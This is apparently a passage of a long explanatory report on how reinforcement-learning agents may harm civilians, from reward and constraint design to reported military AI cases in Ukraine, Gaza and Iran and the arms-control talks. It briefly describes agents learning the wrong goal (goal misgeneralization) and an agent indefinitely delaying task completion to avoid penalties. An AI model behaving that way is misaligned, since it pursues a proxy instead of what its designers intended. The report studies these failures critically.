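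Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead add other people's prospects to the agent's reward. In their main version, the agent acts first and others act after it has finished. At every step, the agent receives α₁ times its own reward. At the last step, it also receives

γ × α₂ × (expected future reward of the others from the state the agent leaves behind),

where α₂ is the "caring coefficient". With α₂ at zero, the agent is indifferent to everybody else.

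They also tested a version in which two agents act at the same time. Each had to make a box in a workshop with only one key, and only the first agent was learning. When α₂ was below about 0.011, the learning agent left with the key, scoring −24 while the other agent scored −123. Above that value it returned the key, and the scores were −25 and −33. Returning the key raised the combined score from −147 to −58. The threshold is the learning agent's one-point loss divided by the other agent's 90-point gain. When α₂ exceeded 1, the learning agent let the other use the key first, which moved eight points from its own score to the other's.

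An agent that weighs people's losses unequally can harm those it gives less weight. In another example, the shortest way to an exit crosses somebody's garden, and the owner loses 20 points if the agent takes it. An agent with a coefficient of zero for the owner walks through. With a coefficient of 1 it goes around, and with 10 it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces a third person to take a longer route. The agent's designer decides whose losses count and by how much, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that somebody could also set the coefficients to make an agent reduce other people's wellbeing. In a conflict, a designer would presumably give the enemy a low or negative coefficient, so a civilian whom the agent mistook for an enemy would have little or no protection.

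Adding up prospects also lets the agent offset harm to one person by helping others. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe versions that reward the agent according to how the worst-off person fares, or that give no credit for improvements. They also note that in the version where the others act after the agent, it might put off finishing its task indefinitely, because the reward counts the others' losses only when it finishes.

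### Harmless alone, harmful together

One robot carrying a large shelf through a corridor is a minor nuisance, but several at once can block the way for people. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, address this kind of harm, which arises only from combined actions. They divide the penalty among the robots according to what each could have done differently, because equal shares would be a poor guide to what each robot should change.

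Each robot first learns the best policy for its own task. A central monitor then works out the penalty for all the policies together, and a second program asks how low the penalty could have been if one robot had done something else, such as carry a smaller shelf. It gives each robot a blame score,

b = ½ × (highest possible penalty + actual penalty − lowest penalty that robot could have achieved),

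and divides the actual penalty in proportion to these scores. (The full formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The robots then learn new policies that take their shares into account.

Suppose two robots block a corridor and incur a penalty of 10, the highest possible. The first could have reduced it to 2, while the second had no better option. Their scores are 9 and 5, so the first robot's share of the penalty is about 6.4 and the second's is about 3.6. The first has the stronger reason to change, but its share is less than the 8 points of harm it could have prevented, and the second is penalized for something it couldn't help.

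In a delivery test with two real robots, the rate of harmful encounters was 40.3% when each robot considered only its own task and 10.3% with blame assignment. An older method that compares the penalty with and without each robot's contribution gave 38.9%. An adapted version of the considerate agent gave 46.8%, slightly worse than no protection. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute this to the joint penalty, which was smaller with only two robots and so made each less careful. The layout made some harmful encounters unavoidable, which makes the drop to 10.3% more impressive, but this was a single small test.

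In simulations with 25 robots, most of the benefit came from retraining only some of them, starting with the ones that had the highest blame. The penalty grew with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so an eleventh robot could add only about an eighth as much as the first. That is reasonable for a corridor that is already blocked, but if the same penalty applied to injuries, each additional victim would count for less than the one before.

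The method also ranks the task above avoiding harm. A robot considers harm only when choosing among policies that are good enough at the task, and the designer sets how much task reward it may give up. In the square, waiting reduces the task reward by 20 points. An agent allowed to give up 19 would never wait, even with 1,000 people present, while one allowed to give up 20 would always wait if waiting reduced the risk at all. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe an earlier method with the same ranking and consider it unsuitable when the consequences are safety-critical, as injuries to civilians clearly are.

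Shields can also cover a whole team. A central shield can let either robot enter the corridor but stop both from entering at once, but it needs constant communication, which an opponent may jam. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes how to give each agent its own shield so that any combination of permitted actions is safe. In the simplest arrangement, only one of the two robots may ever use the corridor, even when the other is far away. In the paper's experiments, shielding improved safety while preserving or improving task performance, though one of the two shields tested balanced safety and performance better.

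### Rewards for fairness

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues gave agents a dislike of inequality in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). An agent's reward became

own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which it is ahead),

based on what each agent had earned recently. They tested this in games where a group does badly if everyone takes what they can, including one about harvesting apples that grow back. Agents that disliked being ahead did more of the unrewarded work the group needed, and agents that disliked being behind punished those who took too much.

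This makes agents fairer to one another, but the formula compares only the rewards of agents in the group. Suppose five agents each gain 10 points by driving through a crowd. Their rewards are equal, so the formula subtracts nothing. If one of them stops for the crowd and earns nothing, the others are each 10 points ahead of it. With α at 1, the careful agent loses another 10 points for being behind, so the formula discourages it from sparing the bystanders. A designer could include the bystanders' losses in the comparison, but the agent would then need the same information about other people that the considerate agent needs.

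### Learning to avoid the wrong thing

An agent can do well in training and still learn the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin, and they always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent could still jump over obstacles well, but it often ran past the coin to the end. Running to the end had always earned the reward in training, so nothing had taught the agent to seek the coin itself.

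A penalty for harming civilians can fail in the same way. If every civilian in the simulator is unarmed, upright and walking along a pavement, an agent that avoids upright figures on pavements will harm nobody in training. It may still fail to spare a farmer carrying a rifle for protection or a wounded person lying in a field. A constraint on harm wouldn't reveal the problem, because measured harm in training would be zero whichever rule the agent had learned.

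An agent may receive correct labels for civilians and still harm them because it never learned to use the labels, which is a different failure from misidentification. Researchers can test for this by keeping the labels correct and changing one thing about the civilians at a time, such as their clothes, posture or location. If the agent starts harming civilians when only their posture changes, it had learned to rely on posture.

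Ordinary products already encounter people in positions their designers didn't expect. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and caught it. They say the problem emerged only once the product was in use in Asia.

Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a small share of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek and colleagues, 2025) later compared varying levels at random with methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. Those methods were more robust in small grid worlds, though they did not always work. This suggests protecting civilians by searching for unusual people and places that make the agent fail, instead of adding more of the same crowd.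 But the search finds only situations the simulator can produce, and harm counts as a failure only if the score penalises it.

### Holding back when unsure

An agent that can't tell whether someone is a civilian can hold fire, but whether it learns to do so depends on the reward. If it gains 10 points for hitting a combatant, loses 5 for hitting anyone else and gets nothing for holding fire, it does best to strike whenever the chance that the person is a combatant exceeds one in three. To make it wait for 95% certainty, the designer would have to raise the penalty to 190 points.

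The agent's estimate of that chance must also be accurate. As the base-rate example showed, an agent trained where combatants are common will overestimate the chance where they are rare. Even with two independent checks and a 95% threshold, that agent would put the chance at 99.3% for anyone flagged twice and would strike, although 23% of these people would be non-combatants.

Overall error rates can hide a similar problem. A recognition system whose set of possible labels includes the right one 95% of the time could still miss the right label for every medic if medics make up only 1% of the people in the data. Designers who want to protect medics or the wounded therefore need to measure errors separately for each group.

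An agent that holds back also completes fewer missions, as the example of the stuck aircraft showed. A system can pass uncertain cases to a human operator, but that helps only if the operator has time and better information.

### Training against opponents that exploit restraint

An opponent used in training can look for weaknesses that random variation would miss. Suppose the opponent is rewarded when the agent either fails or harms bystanders. With λ fixed at 5, the opponent can still use five people as a shield. It can also bring only three into the square, few enough that the agent will act and hurt all three.

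Constrained training would limit these injuries. As the opponent causes more of them, the penalty weight λ rises until the agent stops acting when three people are present. The opponent then causes missions to fail, and average harm returns to the limit, provided some policy can meet it. But λ adjusts only during training, so the method does not respond to new tactics that an opponent invents after deployment.

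The mix of training situations also matters. If 90% of episodes take place on empty ground and 10% in crowds, an overall limit of 0.1 injuries per episode allows one injury in every crowded episode. Adding more empty episodes would make the agent look safer while allowing it to injure more people in each crowded one. A separate limit for each type of place prevents this, as does a separate limit for episodes in which the opponent uses human shields.

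None of the experiments described here trained an agent against an opponent that gains from civilian casualties. Developers could set up such training with existing tools, since self-play supplies adaptive opponents and crowd simulators supply pedestrians. To find out whether the agent had learned more than how to beat its training partners, they would need to test it with opponents and civilians that weren't in its training, and report injuries as well as missions won.

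## What do deployed systems show, and what can limits on use prevent?

No public evidence shows that a weapon trained by reinforcement learning learned to harm civilians in a real war. The debate about deployed systems centres on a Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, Israel's bombing of Gaza and an American missile strike on a school in Minab. As far as outsiders can tell, human decisions and faulty information explain most of the deaths in these cases. Different orders or limits on use might therefore have saved many people, while a better reward function would have changed little.

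### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 kilometres from the front. One of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided that drone, and Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises the evidence. Operators reportedly programmed the drone, a Molniya, to fly to the station. Once it was close, onboard software chose the object to hit, probably propane tanks.

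Ukrainian investigators found a camera and a small Nvidia computer in drones of this type, but no antenna for contact with an operator. None of the six or so drones in the group was transmitting. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, notes that a missing antenna doesn't prove a drone chose its own target, because it could have been flying a fixed route. The software is better evidence, because Ukrainian experts said the code on the unencrypted computer showed which objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

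Almost all of this comes from the Ukrainian side. Nvidia confirmed only that the device in the reporters' photograph was its product. The reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and the newspaper's article doesn't show the one that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, said that if the findings are confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. According to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, she also cautioned that the technology is not autonomous at every stage of an operation.

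The drone seems to have learned to recognise objects. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, said its makers had trained it in virtual reality to track particular objects. That training could have involved reward, but it could equally have been a way to produce labelled pictures of propane tanks. Nothing in the reports suggests that the software was rewarded for hurting people.

According to Rzeczpospolita, the drone hit the wall of a neighbouring building, but it's unclear whether it mistook the building for a propane tank or simply missed. Correct recognition would hardly have made the strike safe, since a propane tank exploding at a working petrol station could have killed more people.

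People reportedly chose the station and the type of object to attack there. Local officials say that drones in these tests have aimed at petrol stations and propane tanks as well as military sites, which makes a one-off mistake less likely. People also decided to launch a drone they couldn't recall. Without a link to it, an operator can't meet the legal duty to call off a strike that turns out to be unlawful.

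### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In Gaza, software helped produce lists of targets and people carried out the strikes. The main account is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. A second system, Gospel, recommended buildings to attack.

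The officers said the army hand-checked a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The people it wrongly marked included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and men who shared a militant's name. In the first weeks of the war, the army reportedly allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. On several occasions, it reportedly approved a strike on a senior commander that was expected to kill more than 100 civilians.

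The Israeli army denied much of this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition. It also said that it assesses each strike individually and does not carry out strikes when the expected civilian harm is excessive. The army and the officers could be describing the same software in different words, but their accounts of how people used it can't both be right. The error rate and the casualty limits come from anonymous testimony, and nobody outside the army can check the sample.

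If the officers are right, Lavender was a recognition model that learned to identify people whose behaviour resembled that of known militants. One source said its developers had counted employees of Gaza's Hamas-run security ministry as militants in the training data. A model trained on such labels will mark more people like those employees as militants, and a test that uses the same labels will count those results as correct. The true share of civilians on the list could therefore be higher than 10%.

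The reported limits on civilian deaths could have led to far more deaths than the reported errors. Suppose the army makes ten strikes on people Lavender has marked as junior militants. At an error rate of 10%, about one of the ten targets is a civilian. At a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike, the ten strikes may kill up to 150 other civilians. The real number may have been much lower, but the reported policy would have permitted all 150 deaths even if the recognition model had been perfect.

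The officers also said that the army often struck suspects in their homes at night, because they were easier to find there. People made that choice too, and it put the suspects' families in danger.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, while Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports more than 170. President Trump said on 7 March that Iran was responsible. ProPublica reports that he gave no evidence and that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

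Bloomberg later described the findings of an internal Pentagon investigation, citing officials familiar with it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* sets out those findings in detail. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images showed that the school had since been walled off from the base and had separate entrances and a playground. An intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the targeting database.

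The military planned the attack with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps choose and rank targets. According to the officials, some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag outdated information. The planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets. The command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and the team did not review the school.

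Palantir denies that it was responsible for checking the data in Maven or finding gaps in the intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes this reply and a source who said Palantir later built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target. These tools show that such a check was possible, but they don't show that Palantir had ever promised to do one.

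Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports a competing account, in which people worked from outdated information and had little reason to doubt it because they hadn't compared new satellite images with old ones. The two accounts are closer than their headlines suggest, since relying too much on software is also a human failing, but they differ on how much the software mattered. If planners had used the same database with older tools, the entry for the school would still have been wrong, but they would have prepared fewer targets in the time available and might not have reached the school that day.

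The school was misidentified, since a correct entry would presumably have kept it off the list. The mistake did not come from a camera or a learned model misreading a scene. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude was built into Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. No source says Claude proposed the school, and later tests in which language models marked it on satellite images can't show what happened in February.

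The Pentagon has not published its report. In mid-October, Bloomberg's sources said the report had been nearly complete for several months, and that aides to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth meant to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the investigation was still going on, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not disclosed the causes of the strike. Bloomberg's account therefore remains the best available, but it depends on officials who may have reasons to blame one part of the process over another. A UN-backed fact-finding mission has separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike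 was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime.

### Would anyone know if a weapon had learned to harm civilians?

No policy in these cases is publicly known to have been trained on reward, let alone rewarded for harming civilians. This is only weak evidence that no such weapon exists, because one would be hard to recognise from the outside. Developers use the reward during training, and the finished drone doesn't need to store it. Even investigators who recovered a drone's complete, unencrypted computer could find the policy without learning what its training had rewarded.

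Investigators could learn more by running the recovered policy in a simulator. If the drone attacked the same tanks whether or not people stood beside them, it would appear indifferent to those people. If it waited for a crowd to gather, or passed over a nearer tank for one with people around it, that would suggest it had learned to seek people out. Investigators would still need training records, or a comparison with an untrained version, to show that reward had produced the behaviour.

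### Quotas, ceilings and deadlines

Commanders can make a system far more dangerous to civilians by demanding more targets, even if nothing it has learned changes. Suppose a recognition model ranks people by how likely they are to be combatants. The first 1,000 people on its list include 900 combatants, the next 1,000 include 600, and the third 1,000 include 300. If commanders ask for the top 1,000 people, 10% are civilians, but if they ask for the top 3,000, 40% are.

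Abraham's sources describe pressure of this kind, with superiors constantly demanding more targets. His earlier investigation, *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023), quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, as saying that analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while in the 2021 war a machine produced 100 in a day. A better system might find real targets that analysts had missed, so more targets need not mean worse ones. But once the strongest candidates are used up, meeting a fixed quota requires choosing weaker ones.

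The cost weight λ counts each expected injury against a strike. A ceiling of 20 civilian deaths rules out only strikes expected to kill more than 20, and expected deaths up to that number don't affect the decision. A planner who could kill a militant in a building with 15 other people, or wait until he is alone on a road, has no reason under this rule to wait. Lowering the ceiling to 5 would rule out the strike on the building at once, with no retraining. The ceiling also applies to each strike separately, so 1,000 strikes with a ceiling of 15 could kill 15,000 civilians without breaking it.

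The law sets no such numerical ceiling, and a strike below the ceiling can still break the rules on proportionality and precautions. A ceiling can be useful as an additional limit, or as the point at which a more senior officer must decide, but it becomes dangerous when staff treat every strike below it as approved.

Deadlines mainly affect how carefully people check. The officers who spoke to Abraham said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. At that speed, one person could get through 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks, compared with nearly 18 years at an hour per name. An army that wants to strike thousands of people within weeks must therefore employ many reviewers or accept very short reviews. The decision to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours created similar pressure in Minab.

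### Does human approval protect civilians?

The usual safeguard is to require a person to approve each strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says humans kept the final decision on what to attack in Iran, and the Israeli army says analysts check each target. If both statements are true, the Minab strike and any mistaken strikes in Gaza went ahead with human approval.

People tend to accept what a machine tells them even when they have evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students use a simplified flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them to events they had to respond to. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid gave wrong advice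 that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The participants were not soldiers, but their task was in one way easier than reviewing targets, because the correct information was in front of them.

Experience with AI may help reviewers judge its advice, but more experience isn't always better. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among people who knew more. A short training course could therefore leave reviewers worse off than no training.

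The content of a review matters as much as its length. According to Abraham's sources, the 20-second review mainly confirmed that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This would catch the error if the system had flagged a militant's wife, but not if it had flagged a man who worked in civil defence or had the same name as a militant.

Several reviewers add little protection if they all rely on the same wrong database entry. In Minab, the target passed review by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, and according to Bloomberg's sources, confidence in the entry remained high throughout. The analyst's 2019 note was the independent evidence they needed, but it was in a system they were not using.

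CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, reached a similar conclusion long before Minab. In *Redefining Human Control* (2018), Larry Lewis drew on CNA's studies of civilian casualties in American operations. He found that human control of the trigger alone does not protect civilians enough, because people at the trigger also make mistakes. Much of civilians' protection comes from earlier steps, such as collecting intelligence, planning the attack and checking for civilians nearby.

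The American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 illustrates his point. The aircraft's crew could see the building and controlled the guns, but they had matched a verbal description to the wrong place. They killed 42 people. The hospital was on the military's list of protected sites, and the crew had sent its coordinates to headquarters before firing, but nobody there recognised them.

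Human approval can still be useful because someone has to remain accountable for a strike, and a reviewer can stop a bad one if they have time, separate information and the authority to refuse. Without those three conditions, approval mostly serves to record who was responsible.

### Using AI to prevent harm

A computer could have checked the Kunduz coordinates against the list of protected sites in a fraction of a second. Lewis and Ilachinski propose a range of automated checks in CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022). Some systems would warn when civilians enter a target area, or when the area has changed since planners estimated the likely harm. Others would flag a mismatch between the intended target and where the weapon is aimed, or recognise protective symbols such as the red cross.

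A system that detected changes might have prevented the Minab strike, since the walls and the playground were visible from above. Palantir's later tools, as Bloomberg's source describes them, serve much the same purpose. A Lawfare (a site about law and national security) analysis of the strike argues that AI multiplies the effect of bad data. It also argues that the US military already has the tools to reduce civilian harm but lacks the institutional commitment to use them. Central Command's team was cut from ten people to one, which supports the second point.

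CNA offers plausible proposals, not results from war. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, warns that many claims about how well military AI works remain untested. Crews will learn to ignore a warning system if most of its alarms are false, and an opponent can exploit the system by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck.

Commanders could also use the improvement to carry out more strikes. If 100 strikes kill two civilians each, 200 civilians die. If better warnings halve the deaths per strike and faster planning triples the number of strikes, 300 die. A military that reports only deaths per strike could present this as progress. Evaluations of such systems should therefore count total civilian harm as well as harm per strike.

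### Limits on target, place and time

Limits on use do not depend on an agent having learned the right thing. The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, understand and explain, as well as those that target people. For all others, it wants limits on the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which forces use them. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off. The underlying concern, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is that users probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

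The ICRC suggests limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missile launchers. A propane tank would not qualify, because it is a civilian object unless someone uses it for a military purpose. This limit also avoids the hardest judgement, since a weapon that may attack only armoured vehicles does not have to distinguish a fighter from a farmer carrying a rifle. It could still hit a crew trying to surrender, or people walking past.

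Limiting the area a weapon searches reduces the number of civilians it could wrongly attack. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks one in every 100,000 civilians it observes, and a city has 5,000 people per square kilometre. Searching one square kilometre would produce 0.05 wrongful attacks on average, and searching ten would produce 0.5. Limiting the time a weapon operates also helps, because a commander's knowledge of the target area goes out of date. If there is a 1% chance each minute that a civilian walks into an empty target area, the chance that one has entered is about 10% after ten minutes and 45% after an hour.

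The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply. A trained network can be very reliable in familiar conditions and fail badly elsewhere, so whether it is predictable depends on where people use it. A weapon that keeps learning after deployment seems the clearest candidate for a ban, because its behaviour may no longer match anything its developers tested.

Several of these limits would have ruled out the reported attack in Zaporizhzhia. The object was not military by nature, the station was in a city, and nobody could supervise the drone or switch it off. But the limits would not have covered Lavender, Gospel or Maven. People approved the targets and launched the weapons in Gaza and Minab, so these systems fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. The most lethal of these cases therefore need other rules, such as rules on how old intelligence may be, how many targets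 one reviewer may approve in a day and who must check for civilians. Planners could also apply the limits on area and duration in such cases, but a rule about autonomous weapons would not require it.

### What tests before use would have to measure

A useful test would measure what share of the civilians within a system's reach it harms, and what share of its strikes hit civilians. It would use the mix of fighters and civilians expected where forces plan to use the system, because with the same recognition model, a much larger share of strikes are wrongful where fighters are rare. It would also report errors separately for medics, wounded soldiers and people surrendering, and include opponents who look for ways to exploit the system.

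Detecting rare errors requires very large tests. If a system harms nobody in 300 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that it does so in fewer than about 1% of cases. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Few militaries could stage that many realistic exercises, so most of the trials would have to run in simulators, which may leave out the conditions that cause errors in the field.

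Where a person approves the strikes, the test has to include that person. A military could insert false targets, such as a school with an outdated entry, into a reviewer's normal workload and count how many the reviewer rejects, much as airports insert images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff check. It could then repeat the test with 20 seconds per target and with 20 minutes. The results would be better evidence of human control than a rule requiring somebody to press a button.

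### US policy on human judgement

The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. The judgment may consist of deciding to send the weapon to a particular area with particular instructions, which is roughly what the operators in Zaporizhzhia reportedly did.

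The directive is stricter about testing. Developers must show that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

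As written, these rules address many of the weaknesses of simulated tests. But the Pentagon decides what counts as "appropriate", and the rules largely exclude targeting software such as Maven because they concern weapons. Minab also showed that a safeguard can achieve little when the people responsible for it are gone.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the group's draft as a record of where states agreed. Stop Killer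 Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft.

According to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*, about 100 countries at the November conference backed binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Supporters want prohibitions and restrictions in law because national policies differ and governments can change them at will. The United States has long argued that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons and that autonomy can make strikes more accurate. Russia also considers existing law sufficient. CNA's work gives some support to the American claim about accuracy, but a treaty that limits where and against what people may use these weapons would not necessarily ban more accurate ones.

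The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. Løvold (2026), who clearly favours a treaty, describes the final night in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Around 2:00, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

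The parties agreed to spend two years elaborating an instrument by consensus, but not to negotiate a treaty. According to the Turkish outlet A News, the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said the way to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, since the group now has to produce an instrument instead of a list of elements, but a single state can still prevent it from becoming law.

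Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the convention. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Governments made the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the convention after it had failed to produce bans. The United States, Russia and Israel joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could have much stricter rules, but it would probably not bind these three states, whose strikes are described here.
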